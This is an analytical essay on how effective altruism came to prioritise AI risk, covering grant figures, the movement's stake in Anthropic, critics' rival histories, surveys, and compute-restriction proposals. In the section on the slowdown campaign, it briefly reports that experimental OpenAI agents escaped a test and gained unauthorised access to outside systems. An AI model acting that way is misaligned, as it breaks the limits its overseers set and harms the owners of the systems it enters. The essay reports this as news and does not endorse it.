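| After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he found that AI researchers had mostly ignored the problem and had no concrete reasons for dismissing it | No, it concerns expert opinion |
| Bostrom's *Superintelligence* won praise, the AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that the problem existed, and the book's critics were unconvincing | No, it also concerns expert opinion |
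| New methods of machine learning suggested that agents might be easier to build than tools, and that people would struggle to see how either worked | No, it is technical |
| He expected powerful AI sooner than before | No, it is a forecast |
| He had come to trust effective altruists' arguments more | Not in itself, though many of them leaned towards utilitarianism |
| A potentially huge problem had received very little attention | Partly, since it compares how much good money can do, but people with other moral views make such comparisons |

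Karnofsky's case is about as close to an experiment as such records allow, because his other beliefs changed while the moral argument stayed the same. He knew Bostrom's argument from 2007 but did not act on it for years. By 2016 he had changed his beliefs about experts, technology and timing, and his priorities had changed too. The utilitarian argument was therefore not enough to persuade him, though it may have been necessary, because without it he might never have looked into AI. He also wrote that what little attention AI risk had received was largely due to people in effective altruism.

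Karnofsky had expressed the same doubts in posts from 2010 and 2012, before he had any change of mind to justify. This weakens the possible objection that he chose respectable reasons because he was explaining himself in public.

His general approach to giving was closer to utilitarianism. Open Philanthropy calls it "hits-based", meaning that most grants may fail as long as a few succeed spectacularly. This expected-value reasoning favours long shots. Karnofsky wrote that as he grew more positive about risky, long-term projects, he also saw more point in trying to anticipate the dangers of AI.

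Starting in 2019, a research team examined the beliefs behind these priorities. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalls that an early summary of the team's hypotheses was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". These are claims about what AI will be like and what it will do, so someone who cares only about people now alive could accept all four.

### Grants by year

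Open Philanthropy took several years to start spending heavily. In a talk published by Open Philanthropy (2017), Karnofsky said that 2016 was its first year of giving at a high level, when it gave over $100 million across all its causes apart from GiveWell's top charities. Greaves and MacAskill put Open Philanthropy's spending on AI risk at under $30 million a year in 2021.

The foundation changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. More recent figures come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026):

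| Year | AI safety and security research, and recruiting people to the field | Protection against biological threats |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Over $150 million so far |

In August 2026, Coefficient committed $352 million to AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI-safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. A few people acting on their beliefs about AI can commit very large sums quickly, because a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after first speaking to the foundation, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got an initial $10 million to set up an institute.

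Coefficient gives two main reasons for the increase: powerful AI may arrive within a few years, and organisations need time to grow before an expected wave of new donations reaches them. Neither reason depends on giving moral weight to future generations.

A growing share of the movement's money has also gone to AI. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) calculates that nearly $490 million of Coefficient's roughly $840 million in grants in 2025, or 58 per cent, went to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI. Global health and development got about $150 million, or 18 per cent. The socialist magazine argues that AI safety fails the movement's own tests: it isn't tractable, because nobody has a reliable plan for making AI safe, and it isn't neglected, because a company founded in the name of safety is worth $1.5 trillion.

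The second point is flawed because investment in AI is not the same as spending on making it safe. Anthropic's value reflects the profits investors expect, and the company could spend most of its money on computers and products while safety research remained short of funds. But Jacobin also points out that some safety research, including work on training models on human feedback, has made AI products better. If so, donors to safety research may be subsidising work that companies would have paid for anyway.

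Jacobin complains more broadly that grants for conferences, think tanks and fellowships support a small, privileged circle. Fellowships do help spread the movement's ideas by paying people to build careers around them. But grants going to insiders are poor evidence of self-dealing, just as it isn't suspicious that most cancer research grants go to cancer researchers. The complaint would be stronger if outsiders with better proposals were losing to insiders with worse ones, but annual totals are not enough to tell whether this happens.

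A week after the article appeared, Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient and Good Ventures had now committed $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations over three years, including $2 billion to expand its malaria work. The 2026 portion is $1 billion, about as much as Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety this year.

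In addition to Moskovitz and Tuna's money, Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Its grants are only part of all spending on AI safety, since AI companies also employ their own safety researchers.

### The movement's stake in Anthropic

Some of the money for AI safety comes from investments in AI. Bass (2026), a hostile critic posting on X, estimates that Good Ventures' shares in Anthropic were worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, and says they make up most of its portfolio. His estimates, which he calls an audit, may be wrong by a wide margin.

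Friendlier sources confirm that the movement has a financial interest in AI. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announces that some of the proceeds will pay for bed nets. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), the grantmaker Austin Chen suspects that the fortunes of Moskovitz and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn depend heavily on AI. Chen asked colleagues how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80 per cent of their value within two years. One passed on a 10 per cent estimate from Anthropic's model Claude and thought the true figure might be higher. On Bass's numbers, such a fall would cut Good Ventures' stake to about $1.5 billion.

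Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. It raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Money raised by selling new shares belongs to the company, but charities benefit when employees and early investors sell or donate their own shares. For example, if people sympathetic to effective altruism owned 1 per cent of Anthropic and gave away half, charities would get $7.5 billion, more than seven times what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

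Some forecasts are far higher. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported in September that the next $40 billion a year depended on two stock-market listings. That would be about forty times Coefficient's current annual AI-safety budget. The figure relies on the hope that newly rich people will donate, and many of them may use the money for other things.

It is also unclear how many of them are effective altruists. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and counts Dario Amodei among the first effective altruists. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, describes the new millionaires as open effective altruists, secret ones, or people at least curious about the movement. The last category is very broad. People do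 move between the movement and Anthropic. Carlsmith, for example, led Open Philanthropy's team on its basic beliefs about AI and left in 2025 to help design Claude's character.

Hendrycks relies on ties like these when he warns about utilitarians inside AI companies, but the ties are weak evidence of what any particular employee believes. Only about half of the effective altruists in the 2017 survey leaned towards utilitarianism, and an employee who merely has friends in the movement is presumably less likely to lean that way.

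People who fear AI do not all support Anthropic either. The day before the flotation, Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety published the MisAnthropic Statement, which soon had more than 1,000 signatories, including winners of the Nobel Prize, the Turing Award and the Fields Medal. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns against. The organisers also criticised its decision in February to drop commitments to pause unilaterally. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, so they are unlikely to have shared a view of AI risk. But many of the people most worried about extinction were evidently willing to attack the company at a very bad time for it.

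### Rival histories

Several historians and critics think the movement's own account of how it came to focus on AI is misleading. The boldest claim is that the movement aimed at AI from the start and presented itself to the public as charity. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, calls the movement a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". She found that in 2002 the Singularity Institute was already asking for donations in nearly utilitarian language, promising the "largest possible amount of real good to the greatest number of people". At the time it was promoting superintelligent AI as a cure for poverty and disease.

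In the same year, the transhumanist James Hughes advised his colleagues to drop their libertarian image and stress safety and fairness. Gleiberman argues that they then learned to warn about dangerous technologies while still trying to create them. She calls this "inoculation", meaning they admitted their project's flaws to protect it from attack. Effective altruism then gave them a respectable setting. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, she describes global poverty as "merely a stepping stone" and says leaders discussed their core cause mainly among themselves.

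Gleiberman's documents are good evidence about Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's circle, which did want advanced AI before it had any connection with charity for the poor, but much weaker evidence about the movement as a whole. GiveWell declined to recommend the Singularity Institute for years, which would be strange if GiveWell were a front for a pro-AI campaign. The recent $4.5 billion for global health would also be a very large sum to spend on a cover. She could reply that this money came long after the period she studied, and that recruiters who led with bed nets knew that many recruits would end up working on AI. That may be true of some recruiters, but recruiters for any cause tend to begin with what newcomers find easiest to accept, and they can sincerely believe in it.

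Crary claims that longtermism came before effective altruism and grew out of Silicon Valley. Yudkowsky used the phrase "effective altruism" in a 2007 post, and Ord was working with Bostrom by 2006. MacAskill introduced the word "longtermism" in 2017 for a view that people at Bostrom's institute already held. Crary also reports that Tallinn helped found a centre on existential risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group that received $14 million from Musk and $650 million from the cryptocurrency pioneer Vitalik Buterin.

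She is right that Bostrom's argument is older than the movement, but her evidence that effective altruism itself stemmed from discussions about AI is thin. She infers that Ord "would have been aware" of certain ideas because he used a certain blog. Ord had also read Singer on famine, and Singer's argument is enough to explain why someone would give money to poor people. Musk called "Astronomical Waste" "likely the most important paper ever written", but only in 2022, 19 years after Bostrom published it, so his praise and money may explain why the idea spread but not where it came from.

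Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru trace what they call the TESCREAL ideologies to the eugenics movement, which tried to improve the human race through selective breeding. Their acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) summarises their argument that people in these groups inherited the eugenicists' ideas about IQ and dream of a being more intelligent and rational than any human. In their account, people in these groups also picture the future as either utopia or apocalypse, which gives them a reason to build such a machine, despite its dangers, before anyone else does.

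An argument's historical link to eugenics does not refute it. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the statistics of correlation, were both eugenicists, and scientists who despise eugenics use correlations every day. The link would matter if the argument still depended on a eugenic premise. The expected-value case for preventing extinction needs a probability of catastrophe and a number of lives, neither of which involves eugenics. Gebru and Torres have a stronger objection when they question the idea of intelligence as a single quantity that can rise without limit, because some predictions about superintelligence use that idea. However, someone can fear an AI system because it is good at hacking and deception without believing in any general scale of intelligence.

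Many people also came to worry about AI by other routes. Bill Joy was a computer scientist, and Geoffrey Hinton spent his career on neural networks. Silva and Oduro quote Hinton's view that AI replacing humans is a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, and strongly object to it, but do not show that he got it from eugenicists or utilitarians. It is hard to establish whether someone reached these worries independently. Russell, for example, made the public comments that impressed Karnofsky after Bostrom's book came out.

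In a fourth account, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2023), whom Silva and Oduro also summarise, describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a network of researchers who share methods, funding sources and a commitment to preventing catastrophes. Such a network can shape what governments and companies regard as a risk, even if every member is sincere. This account does not rely on secret aims or distant intellectual origins to explain the movement's influence.

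Publication records partly support this description. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied 6,442 conference papers on either AI safety or AI ethics, the field concerned with harms such as discrimination. They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field, and that 5 per cent of papers accounted for over 85 per cent of the connections between the two. However, specialists in most subjects mainly work with one another, and 51 per cent of researchers with at least two papers had mixed the two fields' vocabularies in their work.

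Silva and Oduro used language models to sort 69,290 conference papers into categories. Safety's share rose from 0.5 per cent in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, and only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. That low count is partly a result of how they defined the categories. Each paper could belong to only one, and research on discrimination counted as ethics, so most papers about racial harm could not appear under safety. The growth in safety's share is real, but it coincided with a surge in grants and the arrival of chatbots that millions of people used, and the totals can't separate the effects of the two.

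### A campaign for a slowdown, or a friend of the industry?

In the autumn of 2026, critics drew opposite conclusions from the movement's connections. Wang's investigation for the Stanford Review, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (2026), alleges a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-imposed AI slowdown. On 21 July, OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped from a test and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. A week later, AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter with 1,300 signatories by Wang's count, which asked the government to slow automated AI development.

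Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter. Wang found that Guidelight's Page Hedley had held an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015, spoken at one of the movement's conferences in 2016, and later been a director of Longview Philanthropy, which once received $17.9 million from the charitable fund of the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Hedley's colleague Steven Adler had given money to a political committee that Anthropic indirectly helps fund.

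These connections make it likely that the organisers knew one another and shared a worry about AI, but they are not evidence of premeditation. To show premeditation, Wang would need a plan, message or payment from before 21 July that was meant for this campaign. The FTX money reached Longview before the exchange collapsed in 2022, and Hedley became a director in 2024. A simpler explanation is that people who already feared such an incident saw one and acted. They may have coordinated with each other, as the organisers of any open letter must, but the employees still had to decide for themselves whether to sign.

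Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a public warning about extinction, two months before he would have gained full rights to his shares. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) says that Coxon had belonged to an organised network of people with such fears before he joined the industry, and that the network helped to publicise his departure. Goertzel also thinks the fear was sincere. Coxon could have been sincere and had the network's help, but neither would show whether he was right. The movement's allies do pay for publicity. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reports that a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the safety movement is funding news coverage of AI.

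Williams (2026) makes the opposite charge in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, published the day Anthropic went public. Williams argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that humanists should take the lead instead. The shareholdings and careers fit this account well. If a slowdown halved Anthropic's value, Good Ventures would lose nearly $4 billion on Bass's figures, and charities hoping for gifts from Anthropic's staff would lose too.

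Bass cites the same shares in support of a view closer to Wang's. He claims that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and other groups depend on money from Good Ventures, and that their warnings promote rules that would benefit Anthropic. He says METR is on Anthropic's payroll, although by his own account the money comes from a foundation that owns the shares. The shares are weak evidence of either a plot to slow the industry or a reluctance to slow it, because they are consistent with both. The funded groups' conduct is better evidence. Bass would have a strong case if they went easy on Anthropic but campaigned for strict rules on its rivals, while Williams's case would be strong if they opposed every rule that would cost Anthropic money.

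Both charges also treat effective altruism as a single actor, which is becoming harder to justify. An insider's essay, *The soul of EA is in trouble*, describes a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. Another, *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, argues that the movement should make the transition to advanced AI part of its identity, rather than fade away or return to its original causes. An old forum account shows that someone was once part of this community, but it is a poor guide to their beliefs ten years later.

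Grant records give the strongest evidence of causation when a funder creates something new. Coefficient says part of its job is to help create organisations that it thinks should exist but don't. Researchers whose salaries come from such grants might well be doing something else without them. Proving that a grant caused a belief is much harder, because funders look for people who already agree with them. A useful test would compare the later opinions and careers of applicants who narrowly won a fellowship with those of applicants who narrowly missed one. Even a large difference would show only the effect of the money. To learn whether utilitarian reasoning motivated the funding, one would still need to know why the donors gave, and in the best-documented case Karnofsky's reasons were mostly about AI.

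## Surveys and experiments on who holds these views

Karnofsky recorded his change of mind in unusual detail, but most people who worry about AI have never written down their reasons. Surveys are the closest substitute, and experiments can test how people react to the moral arguments.

### What effective altruists believe

The latest published figure on the movement's moral outlook comes from the 2019 EA Survey. Dullaghan (2019) reports in *EA Survey 2019 Series* that 80.7 per cent of 2,513 respondents identified with consequentialism, especially its utilitarian form, compared with 23.6 per cent in the survey of philosophers that Cremer and Kemp cite. The EA Survey offered four labels without defining them, so a person who merely thinks that results matter a great deal may have chosen the same one as a strict utilitarian. There is also no list of effective altruists from which to draw a random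 sample, and the survey mostly reaches people who follow the movement's newsletters and websites.

The movement's politics are now far from those of the libertarian mailing list where Bostrom and Yudkowsky met. In the 2024 survey, which had 2,078 respondents, 70 per cent placed themselves on the left or centre-left, 7.3 per cent called themselves libertarian and 4.5 per cent were on the right. For this reason, Forlini calls the movement a textbook political target for Trump.

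Pedersen and Moss, in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, report how about 1,850 of those respondents ranked causes.

| Cause | Top priority | Top or near-top priority |
|---|---|---|
| AI risks | 35% | About 70% |
| Global health and poverty | 30% | About 70% |
| Animal welfare | 21% | About 55% |
| Biosecurity | 15% | 62% |
| Mental health | 5% | 19% |

AI has risen steadily as a priority and now ties with global poverty, which was far ahead of every other cause in 2015. When Pedersen and Moss asked how the movement should divide its resources, the average respondent gave about 35 per cent to longtermist causes. People who described themselves as highly engaged gave 38.9 per cent, and the rest gave 29.7 per cent. Jacobin classed 58 per cent of Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants as going to long-term and existential risks, so the main funder seems to favour these causes more than the movement's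 members do.

Respondents tended to rate AI as a higher priority, and poverty and climate change as lower ones, if they agreed that the very long-term future matters most, accepted long shots, or thought that most future value lies in digital minds. This is the best available evidence that longtermist and expected-value reasoning is linked to concern about AI. But the same ideas did not predict how people rated biosecurity or nuclear security. If concern for the far future fully explained the AI ratings, it ought to raise those ratings as well, since an engineered pandemic could also end human history.

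It is also unclear which view leads to the other. Someone may become a longtermist and then worry about AI, or worry about AI and then be drawn to longtermism. A reader of the report asked why anyone would call AI a longtermist cause when many members expect it to be dangerous within ten years. Moss replied that people who rated AI highly gave almost twice as much to the "longtermist" category. But the category's full label was "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)", so a respondent who feared AI only for the sake of people now alive would probably have put the money there too. Moss also cites a separate question about the long-term future, which is better evidence.

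Effective altruists are divided over longtermism, with one cluster agreeing that the far future matters most and another disagreeing. They are mildly sceptical that digital minds will account for most of the future's value, which counts against the assumption that the typical effective altruist would give the universe to machines. In an earlier *EA Survey*, most respondents said that the movement's philosophical principles had drawn them in more than its specific causes. But almost a third thought they would probably not have joined if the movement had neglected the causes they cared about most.

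A smaller survey seems to show much less enthusiasm for longtermism. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes two 2024 questionnaires, one for about 250 effective altruists and one for about 125 researchers in alignment, the technical work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Only about a quarter of the effective altruists agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, and about 45 per cent disagreed. As a group, they had predicted far more agreement than there was.

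In the forum discussion of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a researcher from Rethink Priorities, which analyses the EA Survey, objected that in its larger samples the most engaged members favour AI and biosecurity. AE Studio replied that its respondents were highly engaged, since they spent more than five hours a week on a cause. But AE Studio had sent technical alignment researchers to a separate survey, which removed many of the people most likely to put AI first. It had also asked how "promising" each cause was. The EA Survey's question about resources is a better measure of priorities, because a respondent can call every cause very promising.

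### Pauses and fear of tyranny

Evidence on whether effective altruists want to stop AI is thin. Denkenberger (2025), in *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, counted 39 votes on the movement's forum. Percentages of so few people mean little, so here are the approximate numbers:

- Never build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks): 5
- Pause now in some form: 10
- Pause after a particular event, such as a major disaster: 8
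- Some other regulation: 12
- Neutral: 2
- Speed up AI in a safer American company: 2

Matthew Barnett, who makes the utilitarian case against delay, chose "no regulations, no subsidy" in one poll and noted that this made him the most pro-acceleration voter up to then. In *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, a companion poll of LessWrong readers, the most popular position was a global pause, either immediately or soon.

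One of the 39 voters left a comment that fits the critics' theory rather well. The voter was reluctant to go beyond a ban on training AI above a certain size, because "it starts to feel authoritarian", but thought stricter measures seemed correct if judged by something other than moral rules. Libertarians warn about the temptation to reason this way. However, this is a single comment in a poll that anyone could join.

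AE Studio surveyed a larger group, alignment researchers, and roughly two-thirds of them supported pausing or slowing AI. They also tended to value liberty, while the effective altruists tended not to. AE Studio did not report whether the researchers who cared most about liberty were less likely to want a pause, but anyone can check this in the anonymised answers it published.

The organisers of a February 2026 meeting on existential risk polled those attending, and *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the answers of the 59 who agreed to publication. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent. When asked which dangers deserved more resources, 43 chose takeovers by people using AI, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards spending less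 on takeovers by AI itself, though those who expected advanced AI soonest wanted to spend more.

A commenter objected that the organisers had invited people who already shared a set of views and had recommended essays about human takeover before the meeting. One organiser agreed that the invitations were selective but thought many attendees had answered before reading the essays. The result is still evidence against the claim that the movement has never noticed the danger of lock-in. It does not show that these leaders share the libertarian fear, because a person can fear a dictator armed with AI but worry little about a government agency that licenses chips.

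### Staff of AI companies

No published survey has measured the moral views of people who work at AI companies. AE Studio's survey included at least one researcher each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but it did not report their answers separately. Its moral questionnaire measured traditionalism, compassion and liberty, and a high score on any of these is compatible with accepting or rejecting utilitarianism. No survey therefore supports either Hendrycks's warning about utilitarian employees or the denial that such employees exist.

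One anonymous answer from the February poll comes close to what Hendrycks fears. The respondent would not count it as disempowerment if people chose to "deliberately empower a successor species that retains many of our values". But the respondent was imagining a choice that humanity makes for itself, while Hendrycks describes an employee who overrides a public vote. Researchers could ask staff in an anonymous survey whether they would override such a vote, although those who would might have good reason to lie.

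### AI researchers in general

If worry about extinction came only from utilitarian premises, it should be rare among people who do not hold them. The best-known test is a series of surveys of researchers that the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The group published the last one only in September 2026.

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports a survey of 1,580 people who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and 72 per cent wanted more priority for safety research. As Alexander argues, these figures are strong evidence against the theory that companies invented the danger to promote their products. They are weaker support for his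 claim that outsiders are just as worried as company staff, because he gives no separate figure for the staff.

The published results do not show how many respondents are utilitarians. Suppose a quarter are, roughly the proportion of consequentialists among philosophers, and all of them gave a chance of 10 per cent or more. Since at least half of all respondents gave such an answer, at least as many of the worried researchers would not be utilitarians. In any case, utilitarianism offers no reason to forecast a 10 per cent chance of extinction rather than 1 per cent, though it can affect how much someone thinks that chance matters.

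Forecasts of extinction risk from AI are unreliable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, found that between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. The 2024 result is therefore not clear evidence of growing alarm. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking about extinction at all promotes the idea. Estimates from professional and amateur forecasters vary even more. In a forecasting tournament cited in the comments on the February poll, the middle 90 per cent of estimates of the extinction risk from AI by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37 per cent, excluding seven people who answered zero.

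In another survey, reported in RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3 per cent of researchers named an out-of-control system that threatens humanity as their greatest worry about AI. Malicious use came first with 11 per cent, followed by misuse with 10 per cent and misinformation with 9 per cent. The two surveys do not contradict each other, since someone can think extinction has a one-in-ten chance and still worry more about a harm that is already happening. But if half of all researchers firmly believed there was a one-in-ten chance of everybody dying, more than 3 per cent would probably name it as their greatest worry. Many of them have probably given the number little thought.

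Experts also share some of the critics' concern about power. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a study from late 2025 in which 272 international experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They put the centralisation of power among the five risks likely to do the most severe harm by 2030. They also thought it was one of five risks that would still have more than a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe after practical precautions. But "catastrophe" could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which a single bad hurricane can cause, so the finding is only weak evidence about extinction or permanent tyranny.

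*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, bears on the charge that utilitarian reasoning made people favour global governance. It reports a 2019 survey of 524 machine-learning researchers who had published at two leading conferences and were not chosen for their views on the far future. They placed high trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest, and low trust in national militaries and Facebook. Support for international bodies was thus common in the profession before the present dispute. But trusting the United Nations to give good advice is very different from wanting a world authority that can compel governments, and the survey predates ChatGPT and the arguments about limiting compute.

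### The public

The *Politico* poll showed that fear of AI extends far beyond the movement. Forlini notes that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism, though nobody has shown that the attacks caused it.

Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a poll of 1,509 American adults from the summer of 2025. Sixty-seven per cent favoured a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations were in place. Sixteen per cent were opposed and 17 per cent were unsure. The share in favour is almost the same as among AE Studio's alignment researchers, although the questions differed.

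The pollsters told people that "some experts" had proposed the pause. They did not mention its possible drawbacks, who would enforce it or whether China would stop too, and mentioning any of these might have lowered support. The movement's campaigns may also have spread the idea. Even so, people who had never heard of the total view were evidently willing to support a pause once somebody suggested it.

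### Is extinction uniquely bad?

Most people who want to prevent extinction do not seem to be motivated by Bostrom's reason. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), with 2,507 participants from the British and American public and British student samples. Adapting Parfit's comparison of two wars, they asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Participants then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

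With eight billion people alive, a catastrophe that killed 80 per cent would kill 6.4 billion, and one that killed everyone would kill another 1.6 billion. Parfit's answer was that the step from 80 per cent to everyone is worse than the step from nobody to 80 per cent. Since the second step adds fewer deaths, his answer depends on counting the lost future. In a British sample, only 23 per cent gave Parfit's answer.

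Changing the story changed the result a great deal:

- If the victims were zebras instead of humans, 44 per cent thought that losing the whole species was the greater step.
- If a virus made people infertile without killing them, 47 per cent did.
- If the researchers asked people to keep the long-term consequences in mind, about half did.
- If humanity would otherwise go on to a very long and far better future, 77 per cent did.

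The sterilisation case is the most revealing. It removes the mass killing but keeps the loss of humanity's future, and twice as many people then judge extinction to be uniquely bad. Participants in the original case were apparently thinking about the billions of deaths it described.

Longtermists can fairly conclude that many people accept their reasoning once they attend to it. But about half the participants did not accept it even then, and the highest figure depends on promising participants a utopia, which nobody can do in real life. Schubert and colleagues also questioned 71 people recruited through effective-altruist and existential-risk groups, and a large majority of them found extinction uniquely bad without any prompting. So the movement's moral premise is unusual, but members of the public agreed with its practical aim of preventing human extinction.

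### Impartial concern and willingness to harm

The label "utilitarian" covers two attitudes that psychologists measure separately. Guy Kahane, Jim Everett and colleagues introduced the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (2018). Five of its nine statements concern impartial beneficence, the willingness to make sacrifices for strangers. One is that a person must give up a leg if that is the only way to save somebody's life. The other four concern instrumental harm, the willingness to hurt some people to benefit more. One of these is that a government should use political oppression for a short period if that is the only way to secure its people's wellbeing.

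A consistent utilitarian should agree with all nine statements. Among ordinary people, however, support for impartial beneficence and support for instrumental harm are only weakly related. People who scored high on impartial beneficence tended to show more empathic concern, while those who scored high on instrumental harm tended to show less empathic concern and more signs of psychopathy.

Libertarian critics worry about instrumental harm, particularly the statement on oppression, while Singer's pond argument and the Giving What We Can pledge appeal to impartial beneficence. The 80.7 per cent of respondents who chose consequentialism in the 2019 EA Survey might be generous people who would never support oppression, people who would support it in an emergency, or a mix of both. The survey's four labels do not distinguish between these groups. Even a high score for instrumental harm would not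 prove that someone favours world government or universal monitoring, since a utilitarian may expect both to end badly.

The distinction affects how much other people trust utilitarians. Everett and colleagues ran four studies with 2,086 participants for *The Costs of Being Consequentialist* (2018). Participants saw people who endorsed instrumental harm as less moral and less trustworthy, and entrusted them with less money in economic games. They judged impartial people less harshly. They were less keen to have impartial people as friends or spouses, perhaps because people want those close to them to care about them more than about strangers, but were not less keen to have them as political leaders.

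During the Covid-19 pandemic, Everett and colleagues repeated the test with almost 24,000 people in 22 countries, in *Moral Dilemmas and Trust in Leaders During a Global Health Crisis* (2021). Participants had less trust in leaders who wanted to reserve scarce ventilators for younger patients, and more trust in leaders who wanted to send medicine wherever it would do the most good instead of keeping it for their own country.

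These experiments measure reputation, and a distrusted leader may still be right. But they help explain why the dispute over AI is so bitter. Advocates tend to present themselves as caring impartially about everyone, including people not yet born, which is an attractive trait in a leader. Their critics describe them as willing to sacrifice others' freedom because a calculation favors it, and few traits make a leader less attractive.

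### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

On the left, AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit in Berlin and Zurich that investigates automated decision-making, argues that speculation about superintelligence and the far future distracts from holding companies accountable for the systems they already sell. Scientific American reports the same objection and lists discrimination, privacy and labour rights among the neglected problems.

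In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe draw attention away from the harms AI causes now. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms to society, or about its benefits. They measured how worried participants were about each kind of risk. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Every group remained more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

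This result is good evidence against the idea that readers have a fixed amount of worry, so that each new fear replaces an old one. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage, because the participants saw a few headlines and answered immediately afterwards.

The experiment also cannot show whether talk of extinction diverts money or lawmakers' time from other AI issues. If a committee has ten days for hearings on AI and spends six on extinction, it has only four left for issues such as discrimination in hiring, even if its members are as worried about discrimination as before. But interest in extinction could equally persuade the committee to hold 20 days of hearings, leaving more time for every issue. Newspaper readers' answers to a questionnaire would be the same in both cases.

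Testing AlgorithmWatch's complaint would require records of hearings, bills, officials' working hours and grants, and a way to estimate what would have happened otherwise. Even a sharp rise in AI safety grants would count as diversion only if the same donors would otherwise have funded work on privacy or discrimination. That seems doubtful for donors who previously funded pandemic preparedness or bed nets. Diversion is more plausible in a legislature, because its time is limited regardless of what its members believe.

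## Proposals to restrict computing power, and the charge of authoritarianism

Polls can show that people want to pause AI, but not what a pause would forbid or who would enforce it. Most written proposals for a pause start by restricting computing power. Libertarian critics say these rules would give governments dictatorial powers, and readers can check that charge against the proposals.

### Why chips are easier to control than software

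Building an advanced AI model takes data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them abroad in seconds, but chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons why governments can regulate them:

- Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of power, so it is hard to hide.
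- A government can keep chips from someone far more easily than it can keep an algorithm from them.
- Officials can count chips and measure how many operations they perform.
- Very few companies can make them.

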